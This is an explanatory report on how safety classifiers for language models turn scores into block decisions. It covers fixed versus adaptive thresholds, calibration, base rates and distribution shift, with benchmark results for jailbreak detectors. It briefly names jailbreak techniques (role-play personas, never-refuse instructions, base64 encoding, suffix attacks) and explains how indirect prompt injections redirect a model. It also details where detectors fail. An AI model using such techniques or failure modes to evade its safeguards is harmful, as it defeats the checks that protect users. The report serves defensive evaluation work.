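# Fixed and adaptive decision thresholds in safety classifiers for language models

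## How a safety classifier turns a score into a decision

A safety classifier is a model that scores the text going into or coming out of a large language model for harm, most often with a number between 0 and 1. The surrounding system uses a threshold to turn the score into an action, usually allowing or blocking the text. It flags text that scores above the threshold and allows the rest. Lowering the threshold makes the same classifier stricter.

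Developers add these classifiers as a separate check because training a language model to refuse harmful requests does not make it refuse all of them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), whose *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes work at Google DeepMind that led to classifiers in the company's public models, judge current refusal training not robust enough on its own. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such added defences, distinguishes checks on the prompt before the model receives it, on the model's internal computation, and on the finished response. If a check flags the exchange, the user gets a refusal instead of the answer, so an attacker has to get past both the model's training and the classifier.

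### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a prompt intended to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Common techniques include role-play personas, instructions never to refuse, and requests in an encoding, such as base64, that the model can read but its safety training did not cover.

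A prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions the application's developer gave the model. The user types a direct injection, while a third party plants an indirect one in a web page, email or document that the model later reads, often making the user the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the problem arises because current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. A sentence in a retrieved document can therefore work as a command.

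Prompt injections and harmful requests call for somewhat different detectors, since an injection may concern a harmless subject and a harmful request may not involve a trick. The threshold arithmetic is the same for both. NIST treats detection as one of several layers of defence, and warns that detectors can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

### Where the score comes from

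Most safety classifiers are text encoders, generative guard models or probes. A text encoder reads the whole input in a single pass and condenses it into one vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. In the design described in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a linear layer converts this vector into two numbers, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and a softmax function rescales them into probabilities that sum to one. The "unsafe" probability is the score. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) argues that encoders suit the job because judging a text requires reading it but not generating any. Encoders are also faster and cheaper to run than guard models with billions of parameters.

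A generative guard model is a language model fine-tuned to answer with a verdict. Its score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the next token (a word or piece of a word). Many users of guard models never look at this probability. For example, in its comparison of guardrails, *DARWIN* (2026) takes the written label from Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and several others, and for Google's ShieldGemma compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Picking the more likely of two labels amounts to a threshold of 0.5, so a guard model used this way has a fixed threshold that nobody chose for the traffic it classifies. In the Gemini experiments, general-purpose models prompted for a safety judgement returned a decision without a score, so there was no threshold to adjust.

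A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model it protects, meaning the vectors that the model computes for each token as it works. The model computes these anyway, so a probe costs almost nothing extra. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a description of Anthropic's jailbreak defences, give the simplest form:

score at token t = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

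Here ψₜ is the activation vector at token t, W and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Small probes can compete with much larger guard models. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The probe has 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% of that model's size. On the AEGIS 2.0 benchmark it reached an F1 of 83.5%, against 77.3% for Llama Guard 3. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which the next part defines.) On BeaverTails it scored 82.7%, below WildGuard's 84.4%. Khatri and colleagues took the guard models' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the models, so the comparison is rough.

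Probes and some guard models produce a score at every token of a response, and these scores must be combined into one decision. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents one such guard, explains that a single threshold on each token works poorly because it fires on isolated spikes. A rule that requires a long run of high scores can never fire on a harmful answer of two or three words. *HaloGuard* therefore combines a high threshold that one token can trip with a second rule that needs two tokens in a row. Cunningham and colleagues average scores over a sliding window of tokens, while some of Kramár and colleagues' probes take the highest token score, so that a long harmless document cannot dilute a short harmful passage. Below, "score" means the number that remains after this step.

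### Thresholds and error rates

Write s(x) for the score of input x and τ for the threshold. The classifier flags x if s(x) > τ. Three rates describe the result:

- **Recall**, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of benign inputs that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful.

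Suppose ten benign prompts score 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, and five attacks score 0.35, 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. Different thresholds give different results on the same scores:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 10 | 100% | 30% | 62.5% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 10 | 80% | 20% | 67% |
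| 0.72 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so neither recall nor the false-positive rate can fall, and an operator who wants higher recall has to accept more false positives. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), on a guardrail for Bangla-language models, offers a threshold of 0.43 to balance false positives and false negatives, and one of 0.35 for operators who want higher recall. The guardrail can also send a prompt to review, instead of refusing or allowing it, if the classifier is uncertain.

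AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the scores without using a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one. A value of 1 means every harmful input scores above every benign one, and 0.5 means the ordering is no better than chance. In the example, the attack scores higher in 46 of the 50 pairs of one attack and one benign prompt, so the AUROC is 0.92.

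A high AUROC does not guarantee useful protection, because it averages over all false-positive rates, including ones that no operator would tolerate. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) shows this gap in detectors that read a model's internal signals. One of them, MTK, compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with stored benign and harmful examples. On Meta's Llama-3, MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.962 across twelve families of jailbreak, but with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, its mean recall was 17.4%.

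A small change in the threshold can also change recall sharply. Against one family of attacks on Llama-2, MTK's recall was 11.4% at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%. The scores of those attacks were clustered just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly caught all of them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) concludes that ranking quality and the quality of allow-or-block decisions need separate evaluation.

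### Rare attacks and precision

Recall and the false-positive rate each concern one class of input. Precision mixes the two classes, so it also depends on how common attacks are. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If 1,000 of a million prompts are attacks, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 900 attacks and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign prompts. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%. If raising the threshold lowers recall to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%, the classifier catches 600 attacks and wrongly flags 999 benign prompts, a precision of just under 38%. The higher threshold wrongly flags 8,991 fewer benign prompts but misses 300 more attacks.

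Better recall alone would barely improve precision here, because when attacks are rare, precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate. Even a classifier that caught every attack would have a precision of only 9% at a 1% false-positive rate.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, report the same sharp drop in precision as injections become rarer, this time for a trained detector. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a text encoder, to recognise prompt injections, and it reached an F1 above 0.98 on held-out test data. For the same detector at its chosen threshold, they calculated a precision of 0.893 with one injection per ten inputs, 0.431 with one per hundred and 0.070 with one per thousand.

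The precision a classifier needs depends on what happens when it flags something. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that a callback before a large money transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls can. It also recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible attack rates, since operators seldom know the true one. A chatbot with heavy traffic tends to need a very low flag rate, because even a small percentage of its traffic produces many flags. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 in a million.

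### Two meanings of "calibration"

The literature uses "calibration" for two procedures. Probability calibration concerns whether scores match actual frequencies. For example, about 80% of the inputs that score 0.8 should be harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups inputs by score and averages the gap between score and actual frequency across the groups. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 0.0875 for its own guard model and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, and links overconfidence in existing guards to training that concentrates on a single verdict token.

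In other papers, "calibrating a threshold" means choosing τ so that some error rate meets a target on a sample of data, called the calibration set. This set usually consists of benign examples. The scores do not need to be probabilities for this method to work.

Improving the first kind of calibration can leave every decision unchanged. Shire and Kim applied temperature scaling to their detector, a standard correction that divides the raw output by a constant before converting it to a probability. Expected calibration error fell from 0.0114 to 0.0052. On a set of benign prompts chosen to resemble attacks, the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 stayed at 38.25%, because dividing the raw output by a positive constant never moves the score across 0.5. At other thresholds, individual decisions could change, but the order of the inputs would not, so the available combinations of recall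 and false positives would stay the same.

Probability calibration also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a score of 0.8 is accurate on a test set that is half attacks, so that the odds of harm at that score are 4 to 1. If attacks instead make up one input in a thousand and nothing else changes, the odds become 4 to 999, and a threshold of 0.8 would block inputs with only about a 0.4% chance of being harmful.

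### Ranking failure and threshold failure

When a classifier misses attacks or blocks too many ordinary users, it may have either of two faults, which need different fixes.

In a threshold failure, the scores still separate harmful from benign inputs, but the threshold is in the wrong place. For example, if a software update halved every score for the fifteen prompts in the table, the attacks would score between 0.175 and 0.475. At the old threshold of 0.50, recall would drop from 80% to zero, although the AUROC would still be 0.92. Moving the threshold to 0.25 would restore the old result of four attacks caught and two false alarms.

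In a ranking failure, harmful inputs do not score above benign ones, so no threshold helps and only better scores can fix the problem. If the ten benign prompts keep their scores and five new attacks, disguised as ordinary requests, score 0.04, 0.09, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.25, recall at a threshold of 0.50 is again zero. This time, however, the AUROC is 0.38, and a threshold low enough to catch four of the five attacks would also flag seven of the ten benign prompts.

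Tehabsim and colleagues found both kinds of failure in practice, with the same family of attacks on Llama-3. The detector HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090, so benign prompts outscored attacks about nine times in ten. The detector MTK had an AUROC of 0.918, but it caught only 0.2% of attacks at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. They call the MTK result an operating-point failure, which corresponds to threshold failure in this report.

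The boundary is less clean than in the toy example. An AUROC of 0.918 means that, on average, about 8% of benign prompts score higher than a given attack. If most of the attacks score close together, as they appear to here, a threshold that catches them will exceed a 5% limit on false positives. Whether moving the threshold solves the problem then depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate.

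A classifier can also rank one kind of input badly with almost no effect on its overall figures. Shire and Kim's detector ranked its ordinary test data nearly perfectly, but it gave very high scores to many harmless prompts that discussed security. No threshold they tried kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of such prompts from public sources. Because the overall ranking is so good, they attribute this to where the prompts fall on the score scale rather than to a ranking failure. The distinction would matter little to a company whose customers mostly ask about security.

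### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to set up a classifier and the data it receives in use. Four kinds matter for thresholds, and they affect different rates when the threshold is fixed.

A change in benign inputs changes the false-positive rate. New customers, a new language or a new use for the product can bring harmless text that scores higher than before. One of Shire and Kim's simpler detectors, based on word frequencies, flagged 25.2% of benign legal text while its recall held steady.

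Recall changes when the attacks change. Another of their detectors, the small text encoder DistilBERT, caught only 43.5% of injections that used programming vocabulary, while its false-positive rate stayed low.

When the share of attacks changes, precision changes but both of these rates stay the same, as in the base-rate example. This can happen without any change in what individual prompts look like.

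Changing the model that produces the scores can shift all of them at once. This can happen when a developer releases a new version of a guard model. For a probe, updating the language model it reads is enough. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe built for one target model and leaves open whether its results carry over to other deployed systems.

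Several of these can happen together, and an operator without labelled examples may struggle to tell them apart. The share of all traffic that a classifier flags is πr + (1 − π)f. If that share doubles overnight, the cause could be a wave of attacks or a batch of harmless new users, which require opposite responses.

### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

A fixed threshold is a value of τ that the operator sets once and applies to every input. An adaptive threshold changes with the input, its context or recent data. *PGuard* (2026), a paper on a guardrail for models that accept images as well as text, uses a simple version, with separate thresholds for different categories of harm, for queries and responses, and for text-only and image inputs. More complex versions compute a threshold for each input or revise the threshold as traffic changes.

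An adaptive threshold can move for all current traffic at once or vary between inputs. If the operator moves τ for all current traffic, the scores keep their order, so the system only moves to another point on the existing trade-off between recall and false positives. This is enough to fix a threshold failure. A threshold τ(x) that varies between inputs is equivalent to a new score, s(x) − τ(x), with a fixed threshold of zero. This can reorder the inputs and so, in principle, raise both precision and recall. It can also lower both if τ(x) is based on information that is unrelated to harm or that an attacker can manipulate.

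## How a fixed threshold is chosen and what it assumes

Operators usually set a fixed threshold by keeping the default of 0.5, maximising F1 on labelled examples, capping the false-positive rate on benign examples, or weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss. Each method works only if certain conditions stay the same after deployment.

| Rule | What the operator needs | What has to stay constant |
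|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | Nothing | The accuracy of the scores as probabilities, and equal costs for both errors |
| Highest F1 | Labelled attacks and benign inputs | The scores of both classes and the share of attacks |
| Benign quantile | Benign inputs only | The scores of benign inputs |
| Cost rule | Probabilities of harm and two costs | The accuracy of the probabilities, and the costs |

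### The default of 0.5

A threshold of 0.5 minimises errors if the scores are accurate probabilities for the traffic being classified. Guard models' scores often are not. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guards on 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, and varied the threshold for three of the models. F1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. At 0.5, both guards miss harmful text that a lower threshold would catch.

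A second benchmark supports the same conclusion. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran four guards on balanced samples from six safety datasets and used each guard's own verdict. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. A lower threshold would not catch all the missed items, because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm.

Changing the threshold barely affects the results of some classifiers. Tasawong and colleagues also varied the threshold for a third model, Gemma-3-it 27B, a general-purpose model that they prompted to act as a judge without safety fine-tuning. Its results hardly changed, and it flagged too much at every threshold. Guards that reason before giving a verdict can have the same problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes one with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. With the false-positive rate held to 1%,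 that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

### Maximising F1

Researchers often pick the threshold that gives the highest F1 on a labelled validation set. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of harmful inputs flagged, FP the number of benign inputs flagged, and FN the number of harmful inputs missed. Correctly allowed benign inputs do not appear in the formula, but adding benign traffic adds false positives, so the best threshold depends on the share of attacks.

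In the earlier example, with ten benign prompts and five attacks, F1 is highest, at 0.80, for a threshold between 0.55 and 0.60. If benign prompts become ten times as common and their scores keep the same distribution, F1 at that threshold drops to 0.42. The best threshold is then between 0.70 and 0.75, where F1 is 0.75.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if the scores are calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum achievable F1. F1 is twice the number of harmful inputs flagged, divided by the number of flagged inputs plus the number of harmful ones. Flagging one more input, with probability p of being harmful, adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if p is greater than half the current F1.

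The threshold for calibrated scores therefore never exceeds 0.5, and it falls as the task gets harder. Lipton and colleagues show that if a classifier gives every input the same score, the F1 rule flags everything, however rare attacks are. If the classifier is weak and attacks are rare, an operator who follows the rule could block most ordinary users.

The theorem also helps explain the Southeast Asian results. If the guards' scores were calibrated, an F1 that peaks at a threshold near 0.1 would reach only about 0.2. Both guards separated harmful from safe text far too well for an F1 that low, so their low scores must understate the chance of harm.

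Tuning a threshold on labelled data often assumes that attacks will be as common in use as they are in the validation set. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JAILGUARD*, built a detector that makes eight altered copies of a prompt and measures how much the protected model's answers to them differ. They chose a threshold of 0.02 for text based on results from a random 70% of their dataset, which had one attack for every 1.5 benign inputs. The main results cover the whole dataset, including that 70%, so they probably overstate somewhat how well the threshold works.

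The best version had a precision of 80.6% and a recall of 86.1%, which imply a false-positive rate of about 14%. If attacks made up 1% of traffic, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would be about 6%.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold of every defence it compared by maximising F1 on a single validation split, then tested the defences on attacks built from two other datasets.

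### Capping the false-positive rate

The third rule starts from a false-positive budget, such as 1% or 5%. The operator scores a calibration set of benign inputs and places the threshold so that only that share scores above it. The method needs no examples of attacks and does not depend on how common they are, but it gives no control over recall.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* for a detector that protects models accepting both images and text. They scored about 200 harmless questions from the MOAT dataset and set the threshold at the 90th percentile, which amounts to a 10% budget. The detector design and questions were the same for each protected model, but the threshold was 0.075 for LLaVA, 0.071 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.041 for CogVLM.

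Liang and colleagues set thresholds for rival detectors in the same way and tested them with benign inputs from a different dataset. One rival, HiddenDetect, had an F1 of zero on all three models against MML, an attack that encrypts a harmful request across text and image. They attribute such failures to benign scores that vary too much between datasets, but their AUROC figures suggest two causes. On LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, HiddenDetect's AUROC against MML was 0.45 and 0.34, so it failed to rank attacks above benign inputs. On CogVLM it was 0.91, so most of the loss there came from the threshold.

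A threshold set at a quantile of the wrong data can be badly off. One baseline in the *JAILGUARD* experiments flags text with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is under a language model. Following earlier work, Zhang and colleagues set its threshold at the highest perplexity found in a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The baseline's reported precision and recall imply that it flagged about 94% of benign prompts. Live traffic can differ from a calibration set in the same way, which pushes the false-positive rate away from the budget.

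### Sampling error in the threshold

Even without shift, a threshold from a small calibration set is imprecise. Suppose an operator has 200 benign prompts and sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, so that ten prompts, or 5%, score above it. If the prompts are a random sample of benign traffic and no scores tie, the true false-positive rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 11 and 190, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Its mean is 5.5% and its standard deviation is about 1.6 percentage points.

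For 95% of such calibration sets of 200 prompts, the true rate of false alarms lies between 2.8% and 9.0%. That means 28,000 to 90,000 false alarms per million benign prompts, depending on which 200 prompts were sampled.

A threshold that flags 1% of 200 prompts depends on the two that score above it, so replacing one or two unusual prompts could move it substantially. The same calculation gives a 95% range of 0.3% to 3.6% for the flagged rate.

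The relative error in the false-positive rate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of calibration prompts above the threshold. For a 10% error, an operator needs about 100 prompts above the threshold, which takes 10,000 benign prompts for a 1% false-positive budget and 200,000 for a 0.05% budget. Conformal prediction adds a small correction to the quantile so that the false-positive rate meets the budget on average over calibration sets.

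### Weighing the costs of errors

The fourth rule follows from comparing expected costs. Let p be the probability that an input is harmful, C_FP the cost of flagging a benign input, and C_FN the cost of allowing a harmful one. Flagging the input has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, and allowing it has an expected cost of pC_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, it is 0.8.

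Unlike the F1 threshold, the cost-based threshold does not depend on the other inputs or on how good the classifier is. Lipton and colleagues draw the same contrast between F1 and conventional cost-sensitive decisions. The share of attacks affects the decision only through p, so the threshold on p does not need to change as long as the probabilities remain accurate for current traffic. In practice, it is harder to agree on the costs, which may differ between a rude joke and instructions for a weapon.

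Costs can also show whether a classifier is worth using at its present threshold. Hu compares models by their expected cost per input,

R = (1 − π)FA + πλMiss

where π is the share of harmful inputs, FA the false-positive rate, Miss the share of harmful inputs allowed, and λ the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. When at most 5% of inputs are harmful, the preferred model is OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful items but flagged only 10% of benign ones. At π = 5% and λ = 1, its cost works out at 0.12, against 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B, the model with the best F1 among the open ones. Allowing everything would cost only 0.05. For OLMo to beat having no classifier at that share of harm, a miss would have to cost about four times as much as a false alarm.

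### Correcting for the share of attacks

The cost rule needs probabilities that match the traffic, but developers often train and test classifiers on data in which about half the examples are harmful. Bayes' rule gives the correction. If s is a calibrated score from data with a share π₀ of attacks, and the share in use is π₁, the corrected probability p satisfies

p / (1 − p) = [s / (1 − s)] × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

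A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the input is an attack. If the training data were balanced and 1% of inputs in deployment are attacks, the formula multiplies those odds by 1/99. The result is odds of 1 to 11, or about an 8% probability of an attack.

The same formula converts a threshold based on the relative harm of misses and false alarms into a threshold on the original score. If attacks make up 1% of inputs and the two errors are equally harmful, an operator should flag scores above 0.99. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.91, compared with 0.09 without the correction.

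For some classifiers, the correction only requires adding a constant to the threshold. LLaDA-Guard, the guard model from Lek and colleagues, scores a text by estimating its log-probability given the label "unsafe" and subtracting its log-probability given the label "safe". It flags texts that score above zero, which assumes equal numbers of safe and unsafe inputs. If 1% of inputs are attacks and a missed attack is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should instead be the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6.

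The correction is valid only if the score distributions of attacks and benign inputs stay the same and only their proportions change. It also requires an estimate of π₁.

### Temperature scaling and the ranking

Before any correction for the share of attacks, the scores have to be calibrated on some dataset. The most common method is temperature scaling. For a binary classifier, let z be the log-odds of "unsafe", meaning the raw output for "unsafe" minus the raw output for "safe". The new score is

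s_T = σ(z / T)

where T is a positive constant that the developer fits on labelled validation data. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes scores towards 0 and 1.

With two labels, temperature scaling cannot change the ranking of inputs. It divides z by a positive number and then applies σ, an increasing function, and both steps preserve order. The best reachable F1 therefore stays the same, in line with a theorem in *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) that any score with the correct ranking can reach the optimum. With three or more labels, temperature scaling can reorder inputs.

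As with Shire and Kim's detector, decisions at a threshold of 0.5 do not change. With T = 3, a harmful prompt that scored 0.10 now scores about 0.32, which is a more accurate probability but still below 0.5. The rescaling helps when an operator uses the cost rule, because that formula needs a usable probability.

### How well calibrated guard models are

In October 2024, Liu, Huang and colleagues published the first broad measurements of guard model calibration in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine models, including three generations of Llama Guard, two versions of Aegis-Guard, and WildGuard, on twelve public datasets. Average expected calibration error on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On responses it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%.

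Most models were overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave a majority of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence. Calibration error also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. On a set of jailbreak prompts, its F1 was 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

Liu and colleagues then tried three corrections that leave the guard unchanged. For one of these, temperature scaling, they fitted the temperature on one small dataset, XSTest, and applied it everywhere. Average error on responses fell for eight of the nine models, by at most 3.3 points, and rose for the ninth. The gains were smaller on prompts, where Llama Guard 3's error stayed at 16.1%.

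The second correction, contextual calibration, needs no labelled data. It gives the guard a blank input, records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", and divides later probabilities by them to remove the guard's built-in bias. For a two-label guard, this is the same as replacing the threshold of 0.5 with the guard's score for a blank input. WildGuard rated a blank prompt 99.5% safe, so the correction flags anything that scores above 0.005. WildGuard's average error on prompts rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. The method helped the other five prompt classifiers, mostly by small amounts.

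Batch calibration, the third method, replaces the blank input with the average over a batch of unlabelled inputs. In effect, the threshold becomes the batch's mean score, which makes this an early adaptive threshold for guard models. It raised the average error on prompts for all six guards. Liu and colleagues suspect that the mix of harmful and safe items in the test sets caused this. If nearly everything in a batch is harmful, the mean score is high, so the threshold rises and more harmful items fall below it.

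Later studies report larger gains from temperature scaling. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a single temperature reduced the calibration error of a label-only guard from 4.3% to 1.5%. Hu fitted one temperature per model for six general-purpose models acting as moderators, and calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six models had been overconfident. Hu fitted the temperatures on one half of the pooled data and tested them on the other, whereas the 2024 study applied its temperature to other datasets. This probably explains much of the difference between their results.

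Training can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) finds that training guards for semantic robustness calibrates them at least as well as temperature scaling. Huang and colleagues trained a guard to predict, from the first few tokens of an answer, how often the finished answer would be harmful. On one dataset its calibration error was 2.5%, against 9.8% for the best alternative. The comparison favours their guard, since most of the others were trained to classify existing text rather than predict what follows.

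Good calibration on a benchmark is still a poor guide to which errors a classifier makes. Among the five models that Hu ranks, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but the highest miss rate. Half of the benchmark is harmful, so a temperature fitted on it gives probabilities for traffic with the same proportion of attacks. Temperature scaling cannot adjust those probabilities for traffic in which attacks are rare. To use the cost rule, an operator has to apply both corrections, first dividing the log-odds by the temperature T, then adding the logarithm of the ratio between the odds of an attack in real traffic and the odds in the benchmark.

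## What happens to a fixed threshold when ordinary traffic changes

A change in benign traffic can push a fixed threshold's false-positive rate far above its intended limit, even if attacks stay the same. Suppose a classifier's raw scores (not probabilities) are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for benign inputs and 2.5 for attacks, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of benign inputs and about 80% of attacks.

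Now suppose the company gains new users and the average benign score rises by 0.5. Attack scores don't change, so recall stays at 80%, but the false-positive rate rises to about 12.6%. Raising the threshold to 2.145 brings the false-positive rate back to 5% but cuts recall to 64%.

No threshold can restore both old rates, because benign and attack scores now overlap more, which has lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.92. If the attack scores had also risen by 0.5, the new threshold would have restored both rates.

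The same shift does proportionally more damage when the budget is strict:

| False-positive budget | Rate after the shift | Recall before the shift | Recall after re-setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 80% | 64% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 57% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 28% | 14% |

Often only some of the traffic changes. Suppose a new group of customers makes up 10% of benign inputs and scores 2 points higher on average. At the original threshold, the classifier flags 64% of the group's benign inputs, and the overall false-positive rate is 10.9%. Raising the threshold to 2.27 returns the overall rate to 5% but lowers recall across all traffic by about a quarter, to 59%. The classifier still flags 39% of the new group's benign inputs, which leaves the product nearly unusable for those customers.

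### Thresholds from curated prompts on real traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how well thresholds set on curated prompts work on prompts from real chatbot users. They tested five detectors on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. Four of the detectors use the protected model's internal signals.

- MTK stores 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer of the model, it ranks them by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. If no harmful prompt is closer than any of these ten, the average is 5.5, and each harmful prompt that comes before some of them raises it. An anomaly detector then scores how unusual the sequence of averages is for a benign prompt.
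- GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and computes the gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. The score is the similarity between this gradient and the typical gradient for unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's activations match a pattern associated with refusals.
- A linear probe learns to separate MTK's 800 benign prompts from its 800 harmful ones.

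The fifth detector, a baseline, ignores the model's internal signals and looks for stretches of text with high perplexity.

For each combination of detector and model, Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold that allowed 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a public set of curated instructions. They then applied that threshold to 500 benign prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real user prompts.

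Dolly was a natural choice for the comparison because Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also set 5% thresholds on 200 benign Dolly prompts in some of the experiments in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, which introduced MTK. They reported that MTK caught 95% of one type of suffix attack, which appends optimised text to a harmful request. Tehabsim and colleagues got 92.9% on Llama-2, with a false-positive rate close to 5% on held-out Dolly prompts. The original result therefore roughly holds for traffic that resembles Dolly.

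A fixed threshold does not keep false positives within budget on real users' prompts. On ToxicChat, MTK's false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the budget. The linear probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8% of benign prompts, and GradSafe flagged 7.8% to 30.4%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations exceeded the budget. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged 1.6% because its threshold was too high for real traffic.

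Sampling error explains only a small part of this. As the previous part showed, a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts can easily have a true rate of 8% or 9%. Tehabsim and colleagues allowed for sampling error with an upper bound of about 9%, and most combinations exceeded it even after a correction for the number of comparisons. They also set MTK's threshold on samples of ToxicChat no larger than the Dolly set. This produced lower false-positive rates than the Dolly threshold did, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number.

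Another possible explanation is that some of the "benign" WildChat prompts are jailbreaks, but removing prompts with explicit jailbreak markers made little difference. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, although the transfer was still imperfect.

Real users' prompts score higher than Dolly's. For MTK and the linear probe, one reason may be that 300 of the 800 benign reference prompts also come from Dolly, so new Dolly prompts are especially similar to the reference set. This cannot be the only reason, because the perplexity baseline has no such reference set and still flagged 12.2% to 17.4% of ToxicChat.

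Testing a detector on difficult benign prompts does not reveal this problem. MTK did badly on everyday prompts, but Zhang and colleagues found that it did well on harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a shop owner's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. With thresholds from Dolly, MTK flagged 2% of these prompts, while SelfDefend, which uses a separate language model as a judge, flagged 55%. A quarter of MTK's benign reference prompts came from the same benchmark as the test prompts, which probably helped.

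### The cost of re-setting the threshold

Tehabsim and colleagues next re-set each threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, with the same 5% target for false positives. False-positive rates on new ToxicChat prompts were then close to the target (between 3.2% and 5.4% for MTK), but the detectors caught far fewer attacks. The table gives average recall over twelve jailbreak families for two of the detectors.

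| Detector | Protected model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe | Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Linear probe | Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Linear probe | Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |
| GradSafe | Llama-2 | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
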